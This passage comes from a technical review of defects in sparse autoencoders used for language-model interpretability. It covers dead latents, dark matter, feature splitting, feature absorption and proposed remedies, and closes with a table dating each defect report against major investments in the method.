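Engels and colleagues published a revised version with more cautious claims in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the ranges widened. Linear predictions now accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's length and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector. The often-quoted "about half" is therefore a fair summary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B but not for every model and layer. Engels and colleagues also limited the finding of constant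 nonlinear error to middle layers. They moved the three-part model of the error to an appendix, where they warn that if some introduced error is linearly predictable, the method will wrongly count it as dense activity.

Later experiments have mostly supported the idea that missing features cause much of the linear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had less error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. We would expect this if training on a narrower subject leaves an SAE with latents to spare for features that a general one misses.

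The rest of the error is harder to explain. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared SAEs with Lorsa, another sparse method, which breaks attention layers into simpler units, and found that the two tended to make large errors on the same tokens. The paper suggests that all sparse dictionary methods may share a mismatch with how models represent information, but allows that both methods might just be missing the same very rare features. Shi and colleagues still regarded the origin of the constant error as unresolved in September 2026.

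Even the amount of error is less certain than it once seemed. In some models, a single direction has values so large that it accounts for nearly all of the variance. An SAE can therefore have a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) just because it reproduces that one uninformative direction almost exactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% unexplained in the content, the paper's term for everything outside the dominant direction. The standard FVU understated the error on the content by a factor of about 890. Across the models in the paper, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the content's variance unexplained.

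## Feature splitting: named in October 2023 and first read as good news

The most obvious way to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error is to give it more latents. But a larger dictionary also breaks up some of the smaller one's latents, which is called feature splitting. Researchers disagreed for some time about whether this was a problem.

### Splitting and three things that resemble it

Suppose an SAE with a small dictionary has a latent that activates on anything blue. A larger SAE trained on the same activations might differ from it in several ways:

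- Splitting: the blue latent is gone, and latents for light blue and dark blue together cover the same cases.
- Duplication: two latents with almost the same direction both activate on anything blue, and neither is narrower than the original.
- Composition: a latent activates only on blue squares, which merges a colour and a shape that the model represents separately.
- Absorption: the blue latent is still there but stays silent on navy things, because a navy latent has taken over its direction there.

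Composition is the hardest to tell from splitting. If the larger dictionary has latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, they replace the blue latent just as latents for light blue and dark blue would. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the language model itself represents "blue square" as a single feature. Most of the argument about splitting has been about this question.

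### Dictionaries that did not match

Conjecture's researchers compared dictionaries of different sizes in December 2022, ten months before splitting had a name. They reasoned that two SAEs that had both found the true features should agree, because only one of the many possible dictionaries is right. They measured agreement with the averaged similarity they used on artificial data, but now matched each latent in the smaller dictionary to its closest counterpart in the larger one. If a dictionary was too small, they expected it to learn combinations of correlated features, which would match badly. One that was too large should still contain every true feature, and its spare latents should be dead or duplicates. On artificial data, the average similarity peaked when the smaller dictionary was the right size.

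In activations from a real language model, the researchers saw only a faint version of this pattern, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different latents. They suspected that the causes were noise, incomplete training and dictionaries that were too small. They also said the model might have no consistent features to find, because a spread of directions might describe a feature better than a single one.

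Splitting would have lowered their score. If a broad latent points midway between two narrower ones whose directions are 60 degrees apart, its cosine similarity to each is only 0.87, even though no information is lost. But nobody at Conjecture reported that the mismatched latents were broader and narrower versions of each other, and the undertraining that Sharkey later suspected could also explain the low scores. The mismatch was an early sign that dictionary size mattered, but not a report of splitting.

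### Anthropic's account

Bricken and colleagues described and named feature splitting on 4 October 2023. Their clearest example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

The three latents looked redundant at first. One responded more to letters and another to digits, and they predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent predicted another digit much less strongly. The researchers traced this difference to the way the model's text is divided into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a digit on its own is evidence that the next character isn't a digit. They couldn't explain the third latent until they noticed that it responded to a string that encodes six spaces. The examples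 that activated it most contained stretches of readable characters when decoded, unlike the top examples for the other two latents.

Latents for the word "the" split even further. The smallest dictionary had one for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The 16,384-latent dictionary had one for "the" in machine learning text, which raised the odds of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra and topology, which raised the odds of "quotient" and "subgroup". An even larger dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

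Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find. Many of these features would form tight clusters, with similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so one or two latents cover a whole cluster.

This was good news for anyone planning to scale SAEs. Researchers could choose a dictionary size based on how much detail they wanted, without knowing the exact number of features, and a small dictionary could serve as a summary of a large model. The conjecture also explained why small dictionaries contained latents that activated on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents were puzzling because a model can respond to a single token without using its MLP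 layer, so using MLP capacity for such a feature would bring little benefit. But the model might well have many features for "P" in particular contexts, which a small dictionary would combine into one latent.

In the same paper, the researchers also raised serious doubts. They acknowledged that features might form continuous surfaces instead of separate directions. If so, an SAE could go on splitting them indefinitely, and there might be no correct number of features. They also found that the relationships between dictionaries were "more complex than a tree", because some latents merged as the dictionary grew while others split.

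Bricken and colleagues also asked whether the "the" latents matched features the model actually uses. A model could represent "the" in a physics text with one combined feature, or with two, one for "the" and one for physics. The combined version is sparser, and they acknowledged that their L1 penalty might push the SAE too far towards it. They still thought the model probably used some combined features, because a combined feature can favour physics nouns more sharply than two separate features can. The separate features can only add a preference for words that follow "the" to a preference for physics words.

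### The case that SAEs manufacture narrow latents

In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (22 February 2024), Till argued that splitting mostly reflects the SAE's training rather than the model. Till assumed that true features are atomic (none is a combination of others), that the model keeps their directions nearly perpendicular to limit interference, and that some of them often occur together.

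Till gave no figures, but a simple example illustrates the incentive. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and occur together, each at strength 1. If an SAE has a separate latent for each, their activations sum to 2. A single composed latent pointing midway between them can produce the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59λ each time A and B occur together, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The SAE must also keep its other latents inactive in those cases, which it can do with negative weights. For example, a latent that computes A minus B has an activation of 1 when A occurs alone and 0 when both occur.

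Composition can hide features as well as muddle them. An SAE with only three latents might use them for A alone, B alone and both together, which leaves none for a rarer feature C. Each time C occurs, omitting it adds 1 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by λ. If λ is 0.5, and we ignore shrinkage, omitting C raises the loss by 0.5 each time C occurs, while the composed latent lowers it by about 0.29 each time it is used. The total loss is therefore lower without C if A and B occur together more than about 1.7 times as often as C occurs.

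More latents won't necessarily help, because if A and B occur together in varying proportions, the SAE can use the extra latents for different mixtures of the two. A weaker sparsity penalty reduces the advantage of composition, but it also reduces the sparsity that was supposed to make the latents readable. Till doubted that a good compromise existed, because Anthropic's researchers had found splitting across the range of penalties they tried.

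On this view, the hundred latents for "the" combine one feature for "the" with features for different subjects. If the directions for "the", mathematics and physics are perpendicular, the composed latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share a component. Bricken and colleagues had found that latents with related meanings have similar directions. Their conjecture and Till's account both predict this, so the finding doesn't help in choosing between them.

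As a test, Till proposed adding a training penalty on similarity between the latents' decoder directions. If true features really are nearly perpendicular, an SAE trained this way should reconstruct activations almost as well and find separate latents for "the" and for mathematics. One commenter tried the penalty on a one-layer model with a dictionary of 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 18 latents active instead of 17, but the commenter didn't report whether the combined latents had split into separate ones.

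Another commenter pointed out that with unlimited latents and data, an SAE could reserve one latent for every possible input. It would score perfectly on reconstruction and sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data. Till replied that an SAE's encoder was probably too simple to stop latents from activating on inputs near their own. But if the commenter was even roughly right, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would not return the idealised features of Anthropic's conjecture. The commenter wasn't very worried about this in practice, and thought too much splitting was better than too little, since researchers can still trace a computation through latents that are narrower than necessary.

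### What makes a feature "true"?

Three weeks later, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial data in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They modified one of Anthropic's toy networks so that its inputs combined features from different sets, and compressed those inputs into two dimensions. SAEs trained on the result found the combinations rather than the individual features, whatever the learning rate or L1 coefficient. This remained largely true even when the individual features appeared alone 75% of the time.

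A reader objected in the comments on that post that the combinations described the first dataset better than the features the researchers had labelled as true. An L1 penalty is meant to find the directions that describe the data most sparsely, and it had done so there. One of the researchers agreed that the labelled features were not the real features of that dataset, so the SAE "isn't really learning" composed ones.

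This objection also applies outside toy models. If either of two sets of features could have produced the same activations, the activations alone can't show which set is right, so the evidence has to come from what the model does with those activations.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, May 2024) had a standard of this kind. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had shown that the model represents which name comes first, an attribute with only two values. They averaged the model's activations over the prompts with each value to get one direction per value. Swapping one direction for the other changed the model's answers much as changing the prompt itself would,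 so two directions are enough to capture the attribute.

SAEs trained on the same task used many more latents, routinely splitting this one attribute across ten or more in the part of an attention head that determines which tokens it attends to. Each latent activated on a small group of prompts that had no recognisable theme and mostly didn't overlap with the other latents' groups. Makelov and colleagues called this over-splitting. SAEs with different random starts or different training data produced latents that were more alike than chance would explain, so over-splitting wasn't just overfitting to a particular training run.

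They reproduced the effect with artificial data drawn from two round clouds of points. The natural SAE has one latent per cloud, but they showed that an SAE with enough randomly placed latents can reach a lower loss. This holds for any L1 coefficient, even with unlimited data. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by dividing up a cloud that has no meaningful parts.

That result fits neither earlier account well. If larger dictionaries reveal finer true features, the ten latents should have meant something. If splitting comes from merging features that occur together, they should have looked like combinations, such as a position paired with a name. Makelov and colleagues looked for such combinations but found no clear meaning in the latents.

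Over-splitting also occurred where the SAEs were missing other information. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, the best SAEs for that attention head had a reasonably accurate latent for 85% of the names that were correct answers, but for no more than 10% of the repeated names. Makelov and colleagues attributed this gap to the repeated names' weaker signal, so we can't blame the splitting for it, but the SAEs were not splitting for lack of other things to represent.

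They avoided calling over-splitting a failure, because the two-valued attribute might not belong to the sparsest description of the model's internal state, however natural it seems to a person. In the 2025 version, they also found that newer designs, including Gated and TopK SAEs, let researchers control the model's behaviour about as well as the hand-built directions did, so an SAE can evidently be useful for editing a model even if it splits features.

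### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of dictionary sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They asked whether any SAE could find "canonical units", a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They repeated part of the work with two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

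Leask and colleagues' first method, SAE stitching, copies a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too much computing, so they compared latents by cosine similarity instead. They classed a latent from the larger SAE as "novel" if its highest similarity to any latent in the smaller one was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They classed the rest as "reconstruction" latents, which could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

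An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents compared with one with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. When it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

These figures suggest that splitting used surprisingly little of the extra capacity, at least at this size. The larger dictionary had 768 more latents, and novel ones account for all but 111 of that increase. The 0.7 threshold probably overstates the number of novel latents a little, because a latent that combines three perpendicular features equally has a similarity of only 0.58 to each and would count as novel even though it adds nothing new. But most latents below the threshold improved the reconstruction when Leask and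 colleagues added them, which such combinations generally wouldn't do.

The comparison also helps explain Conjecture's mismatch of December 2022. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match. So well-trained SAEs can learn closely matching latents, and dictionaries of different sizes differ because size changes what they learn.

The reconstruction latents were less encouraging. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, as in Anthropic's account, but others closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combined them. Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes to illustrate why a larger dictionary might combine latents. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it uses two for every coloured shape. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination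 and use only one at a time, which is sparser but contains no more information.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents could be broken into simpler ones by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

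They checked these decompositions with GPT-4o-mini. Given descriptions of the meta-latents that made up a latent, it picked the correct description of that latent from five options for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a small SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary were therefore roughly sums of latents that a small dictionary already had.

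This is good evidence against the idea that a larger dictionary always brings researchers closer to indivisible units. It is weaker evidence that the language model itself builds "Einstein" from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts left out nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. Anthropic's account also predicts that features with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. A model could therefore have a single Einstein feature whose direction lies near those of other scientists and other Germans, and a meta-SAE would still find "scientist" and "German" in it.

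The practical tests did not clearly show which dictionary size works best. On eight datasets, including one of Amazon reviews labelled by sentiment, the accuracy of the single best latent rose and fell with dictionary size in different ways. In another test, Leask and colleagues deleted latents linked to one concept and checked whether a classifier for that concept got worse while classifiers for other concepts did not. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size. We would expect that if splitting spreads a concept over more latents, but the test covered only two datasets. They advised users to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task, and acknowledged that they had studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

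*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) later supported the composition argument. It found that when too few latents can be active at once, an SAE mixes correlated features together to improve its reconstruction, and that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. Too many active latents also caused mixing. The paper supports Till's claim that excessive sparsity produces mixed latents, but not Till's doubt that a good compromise exists. In toy models there was a correct number of active latents, which the paper gives a way to estimate. In language models, the estimate matched the setting at which small sets of latents worked best as classifiers.

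### From curiosity to defect

By October 2023 feature splitting had been observed and named, but few people would have listed it among the faults of SAEs. Bricken and colleagues discussed it under phenomenology, alongside other interesting things that latents do, and used it to explain two findings that had "seemed like bugs". The base64 counts covered only one example of splitting, and nobody had yet estimated how common it was.

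The first sign of a change is a comment Sharkey left under Conjecture's post between October 2023 and January 2024. Sharkey wrote that the features SAEs learn are "probably too granular" and may not be the ones the network itself uses. This is a criticism of feature splitting, though Sharkey didn't use the term or give an argument or example.

Till's post of 22 February 2024 is the best candidate for the first explanation of splitting as a defect. It was a forum proposal with no experiment of its own, so a reader could reasonably have waited for evidence. Makelov and colleagues published some in May, for one attribute in one small model. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the earlier forum version of the stitching paper, already treats splitting as something to reduce and expresses hope for SAEs "with less feature splitting".

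Researchers still had not agreed on whether all splitting was bad. In September 2024, Chanin and colleagues' *A Is for Absorption* introduced absorption as "a problematic form of feature-splitting", which implies that other forms may be harmless. Google DeepMind's team had already given SAEs a lower priority by the time Leask and colleagues presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2025.

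## Feature absorption: named in September 2024, with traces a year earlier

When a latent splits, comparing two dictionaries can show that the broad latent has gone. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains and still looks broad, but it does not activate on some cases it should cover. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that activates on words starting with S but not on "short". A second latent, for forms of "short", activates on that word instead, and its direction carries the information that the word starts with S.

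This is worse than ordinary splitting because nobody can predict the exceptions from the label. If a latent for words starting with L splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, readers can tell from the two labels what each covers. But nothing in the label "starts with S" suggests an exception for "short". The exceptions depend on which words have latents of their own, so users can only find them by checking the latent against labelled examples. That is easy for spelling, but nobody has a complete list of deceptive passages to check a "deception" latent against, and the passages where it activates may all look right even if it misses others.

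### Why training silences the general latent

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" (the parent feature) and c the direction for "is the word short" (the child). Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and each has length 1. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation vector is p for most S-words and p + c for "short".

An SAE with a separate latent for each feature activates both at strength 1 on "short", which adds 2 to the sum in the L1 penalty. If the child's latent instead points along p + c, a vector of length √2, it can reconstruct that vector perfectly with an activation of about 1.41, and the parent latent can stay at zero. The reconstruction is equally good, but the penalty is 0.59λ lower every time "short" occurs, where λ is the penalty's weight.

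The SAE can turn off the parent latent on "short" by changing the latent's encoder weights from p to p − c and leaving its decoder direction as p. The latent's weighted sum is then 1 − 1 = 0 on "short" but still 1 on other S-words.

The saving is the same as in Till's argument about composed latents. But Till's two features could each occur alone, so the SAE needed a third latent to cover every case. Here the only cases are the parent alone and the parent with the child, so absorption needs no extra latents.

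Training can also get there gradually. Suppose the parent's encoder weights are p − δc and the child's latent points along c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the two activations on "short" add up to

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 when δ is 0, about 1.62 when δ is 0.5, and 1.41 when δ is 1. It keeps falling as δ rises, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues give a similar proof in the 2025 conference version of *A Is for Absorption*. They allow the child's decoder direction to be longer than 1, so they find a larger saving.

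### The spelling test

Chanin and colleagues named absorption in a preprint on 22 September 2024, less than two months after the release of Gemma Scope, which supplied most of the SAEs they tested. They wanted a concept with a known right answer for every token, so they chose the first letter of a word. They also showed that Gemma 2 2B could use this information, since it usually gave the right letter for a new word after seeing ten words with their first letters.

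They trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe shows that the information is present in the activations, and its weights give a direction for "starts with S" to compare with the SAE's latents. They then measured absorption in five steps:

1. They found the latent that best identified each letter. If adding a second latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that as ordinary splitting and treated both as main latents, and so on for further latents. (F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches.)
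2. They listed the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent.
3. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other letters, would fall if they set each active latent to zero.
4. They counted the token as a case of absorption if one latent's effect was at least 1.0 larger than any other's and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.
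5. They divided the number of cases by the number of tokens that the probe had classified correctly.

The similarity threshold is very low. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. Absorbing latents usually scored between 0.05 and 0.15, far below the 0.71 of the worked example, presumably because a latent for a whole word represents much more than the word's first letter. The effect on the model's answer is stronger evidence. In a typical case, removing the absorbing latent lowered the relative score of the correct letter by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. A fall of 6 makes the correct letter about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong one.

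Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Researchers had been enlarging dictionaries to reduce reconstruction error, but a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general one. The rate had no obvious pattern across layers but varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs, including some TopK SAEs, that they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

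No single level of sparsity fixed the problem. The main latents in very sparse SAEs were precise but missed many words, and reducing sparsity helped them catch more words but also produced more false alarms. The sparsest SAE available gave the best balance for a rare letter such as Z, while other letters did best with about 30 to 50 active latents. In September the researchers concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough and that "deeper conceptual issues" remained.

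The measure probably understates absorption because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction and cases in which the main latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model will answer, so changing the original word's latents no longer affects the result. The main limitation is that all these rates are for spelling, so they don't show how often a latent for deception or flattery has exceptions.

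Absorption doesn't lose information. The "short" latent still tells the rest of the model that the word starts with S, and a user can recover this by adding up every latent's contribution along the probe's direction. Absorption is a problem for people who use individual latents as detectors, because the detectors miss cases. It also makes circuits harder to trace, because one simple behaviour may involve many more latents than researchers expect.

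### Toy models and tied weights

In September, Chanin and colleagues suspected that absorption came from sparsity combined with features that occur together, but they didn't show it until October 2024, using artificial data. They gave an SAE with four latents four perpendicular features to find in a 50-dimensional space. It found all four when the features occurred independently. They then made the second feature occur only with the first. The first feature's latent activated at 0.99 when that feature occurred alone, but when both were present it activated at 0 and the second feature's latent activated at 1.42. These are almost exactly the values expected from the arithmetic.

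Real features vary in strength, so the researchers next let the parent feature's strength vary slightly, which produced partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent activated at 0.20 instead of about 1, and it did not activate when the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75. A single combined latent can only represent the two features in a fixed ratio, so the SAE used the parent latent for small corrections. A user who counts any activation as a detection would find the parent feature in some of these cases and miss it in others, depending on small differences in strength.

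Absorption can occur even if the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. When this happened 5% of the time, a weak L1 penalty left the parent latent active at 0.61 when both features were present, while a penalty four times as strong left it inactive. A later test found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty but limits the average number of active latents. Absorption helps such an SAE because it frees a latent to represent something else.

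These results suggest that absorption should be common, because one concept often implies another. For example, a dog is an animal, and 3 is a number. But the evidence that it is common still comes from theory and toy models, and the measurements on real models cover only first-letter features.

The researchers also used the toy models to test a remedy, which was to make the encoder and decoder share their weights. Absorption requires the two to differ, because the parent latent detects p − c but contributes p to the reconstruction. With shared weights, a latent that contributes p must also detect p, so it activates on "short" along with every other S-word. Sharing the weights eliminated absorption in the toy models, even with ten features squeezed into nine dimensions, but in that harder case the reconstruction was no longer perfect. The researchers hadn't yet tried it on a real language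 model. They also suggested using the mismatch between encoder and decoder to detect absorption, or even to work out which of a model's features are special cases of others.

The paper's claims became broader as it moved towards publication. The version listed as a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper had "in Spelling Tasks" in its title and presented the first-letter test as a case study. By the paper's oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025, its abstract attributed absorption to optimising for sparsity whenever features form a hierarchy. Absorption was named and measured in September 2024, but the explanation is better dated to October, when it was first tested in toy models.

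### Were the 2023 cases absorption?

Two papers, first posted in September and October 2023, describe latents that don't activate in some cases their labels seem to cover. To establish that such a gap is absorption, a researcher would have to show that no better label could give a rule for the missed cases, and that the latent that activates in those cases includes the general latent's direction. If a simple rule separates the latents, the gap is ordinary feature splitting.

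The stronger candidate is the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied. It did not activate on the prefix "al-" exactly where another Arabic-script latent did. The features are related in the way absorption requires, because this prefix, as written in their examples, always implies Arabic script. Their SAE also had separate encoder and decoder weights, so it could have learned the mismatch between them that absorption requires.

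Other gaps in the same paper follow clear rules. Some Arabic characters take two tokens, and the main latent activates only on the second while another latent covers the first. The main base64 latent skips single digits, which have their own latent. These gaps are predictable once a user knows the rules, so they look like splitting. The "al-" gap looks more like an arbitrary exception for one common prefix.

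But nobody reported the test that would settle it. Bricken and colleagues didn't check whether the second latent's direction contained a general Arabic-script component, or how removing the latent changed the model's predictions after "al-". They also described that latent as specific to Arabic script, not to the prefix, so it might be a second general latent that responds to some of the same text. They did find that the directions of Arabic-script latents were close together, but that would be expected under their own account of splitting as much as under absorption. The case is probably absorption, and because they described the behaviour in words, October 2023 is a reasonable date for the first observation.

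The researchers could have investigated further, because Arabic characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard list of computer characters. This let them score every token for Arabic script automatically, much as Chanin's team later did for first letters. They measured a correlation of 0.74 between those scores and the latent's activation, which they considered substantial. But they mainly wanted to show that latents were not polysemantic, so they said they cared more about false alarms than about missed cases. Chanin and colleagues later observed that most researchers had judged latents by their strongest activations, and that even the more rigorous studies tended to measure only precision. Anthropic had briefly examined recall in its July 2024 notes and found it lower than expected, but had no clear explanation.

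The other candidate comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who found a latent that activated only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents covered the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't", and those after the O in names like "O'Brien". Removing the first latent mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. A better label would therefore be "apostrophe before an s", as in "let's", and a latent with that label would not be expected to activate on "don't".

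Cunningham and colleagues also tied the encoder and decoder weights in their residual-stream SAEs, so the latent could not detect one direction and contribute another, which is further evidence against absorption. The apostrophe example looks like plain splitting, although they didn't report a smaller dictionary in which one latent covered every apostrophe. Feature occlusion, which Makelov and colleagues described in May 2024, differs from both because the SAE misses a feature whose signal is weaker than another's, and no more specific latent takes over its direction.

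### Remedies and what they cost

Tied weights are the simplest remedy, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) still recommends them for preventing absorption. But they limit what an SAE can learn. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying the weights didn't reduce performance in the residual stream but did in MLP layers, where separate encoder and decoder weights also kept more latents alive. Most later SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, use separate weights.

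The best-known remedy changes the training loss instead. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next. The smallest contains only the first few latents, and the largest is the full dictionary. Each must reconstruct the activations on its own, and the loss adds up their reconstruction errors.

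To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent doesn't activate on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If the latent activates, the error is 1. The "short" latent can't reduce this error because the small dictionary has to reconstruct the input without it.

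Matryoshka SAEs recovered the correct features in a toy model where an ordinary SAE absorbed them. Bussmann and colleagues also showed how absorption develops as SAEs get larger, using a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that activated on female words and names, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones and were better at isolating and removing particular concepts. They often kept these advantages as dictionaries grew, while other designs got worse.

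In exchange, reconstruction was slightly less accurate and training took somewhat longer. Bussmann and colleagues took the result as a sign that failures people had considered fundamental might have simple fixes. This view was more hopeful than the one Chanin and colleagues had taken six months earlier, and the evidence supports it for absorption on the spelling test.

But the method makes another problem worse. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with too few latents to represent every feature. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for p and c, and c is present 20% of the time that p is. If the latent points exactly along p, it misses c whenever both occur, and the average squared error is 0.2. Tilting it about 13 degrees towards c makes the reconstruction slightly wrong when p occurs alone but better when both occur, which reduces the average to about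 0.15. The best latent is therefore a mixture, with about a quarter as much of c as of p. Their trained SAE learned a similar mixture, an effect they called hedging.

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, while hedging gets worse as they shrink, so no dictionary size avoids both. To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and trained them further. If the old latents had been carrying parts of the new latents' features, they should lose those parts and move along the new latents' directions. The researchers tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The old latents moved much more in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but they moved more than expected by chance even in the largest.

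The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small, so they show more feature hedging than an ordinary SAE of the same total size. A general latent may no longer have exceptions, but it contains small amounts of unrelated or more specific features. Weighting the errors at each dictionary size differently in the loss balanced the two defects better but removed neither.

Several remedies from 2026 do not change the dictionary's size. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns in which tokens occur together in the training text, which targets the other condition for absorption. This reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and improved several other scores. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy of features directly.

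Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *C²R* (2026), attribute splitting and absorption to the ordinary SAE's loss, which treats each token separately and so lets the SAE use different latents for the same concept on different tokens. They added a penalty for using latents with similar directions, based on statistics from a whole batch of training data. A penalty computed on single tokens would miss full absorption, because the absorbed parent latent and the latent that absorbed it are never active on the same token. In the worked example, the directions of these two latents have a similarity of 0.71, whereas the correct latents would be perpendicular. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption on three models of up to 8 billion parameters, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The penalty might also merge features that the model represents in similar directions, although they designed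 it to distinguish these from redundant latents.

According to *HiPACE* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs performed best among the tested designs at moderate sparsity on SAEBench, a set of standard tests that includes one for absorption. *HiPACE* also points out that such tests score latents on one prompt or one feature at a time, so users can't tell from a good average which exceptions remain in the latent they want to rely on.

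## Were the defects public before the major investment?

The table gives the date of each defect report and the number of months from that report to each candidate date for the major investment. A minus sign means the report came after the investment, and 0 means both fall in the same month.

| Defect | Stage | Date of report | Oct 2023: Anthropic's priority | Apr 2024: two laboratories committed | May 2024: first very large dictionary | Apr 2025: Goodfire's $50 million |
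|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Observed, named | Dec 2022 | 10 | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| | Measured | Oct 2023 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| | Explained | Feb 2024 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Loss degradation | Observed, measured | Sept 2023 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 19 |
| | Explained in part | Feb 2024 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Dark matter | Observed | Sept 2023 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 19 |
| | Measured | By Mar 2024 | −5 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
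| | Named, explained in part | Oct 2024 | −12 | −6 | −5 | 6 |
| Feature splitting | Observed, named | Oct 2023 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| | Explained as a fault | Feb 2024 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| | Measured | May 2024 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 11 |
| Feature absorption | Observed (probably) | Oct 2023 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| | Named, measured | Sept 2024 | −11 | −5 | −4 | 7 |
| | Explained | Oct 2024 | −12 | −6 | −5 | 6 |

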